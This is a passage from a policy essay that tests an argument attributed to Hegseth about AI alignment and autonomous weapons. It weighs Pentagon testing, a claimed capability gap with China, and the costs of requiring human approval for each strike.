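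Hegseth's sentence about alignment is a claim about this fourth premise. It might be true of an office program that drafts memos, where an error wastes an hour of someone's time. It is much less likely to be true of a weapon, because an army can copy a fault into thousands of drones. Acting on an uncertain threat takes stronger evidence when the response can itself do serious harm, so one answer can't be right for every kind of software.

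A real gap would not prove the last two premises. If China fielded a swarm tomorrow that found and attacked ships without human approval, American forces would urgently need jammers, decoys and cheap interceptors. They might also need their own autonomous drones, but the swarm would not show that the Pentagon's review had kept them from getting those drones, or that the drones would work without more testing. If the review was taking too long, the Pentagon could add staff or run tests in parallel before it considered dropping any tests.

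Disproving the claimed gap with China would not show that a given limit on autonomous weapons is wise. Even if China were ten years behind, a rule requiring sailors to approve every shot would still endanger a ship attacked by cheap Iranian drones. Other limits may do no good. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to find out that one of them is a school.
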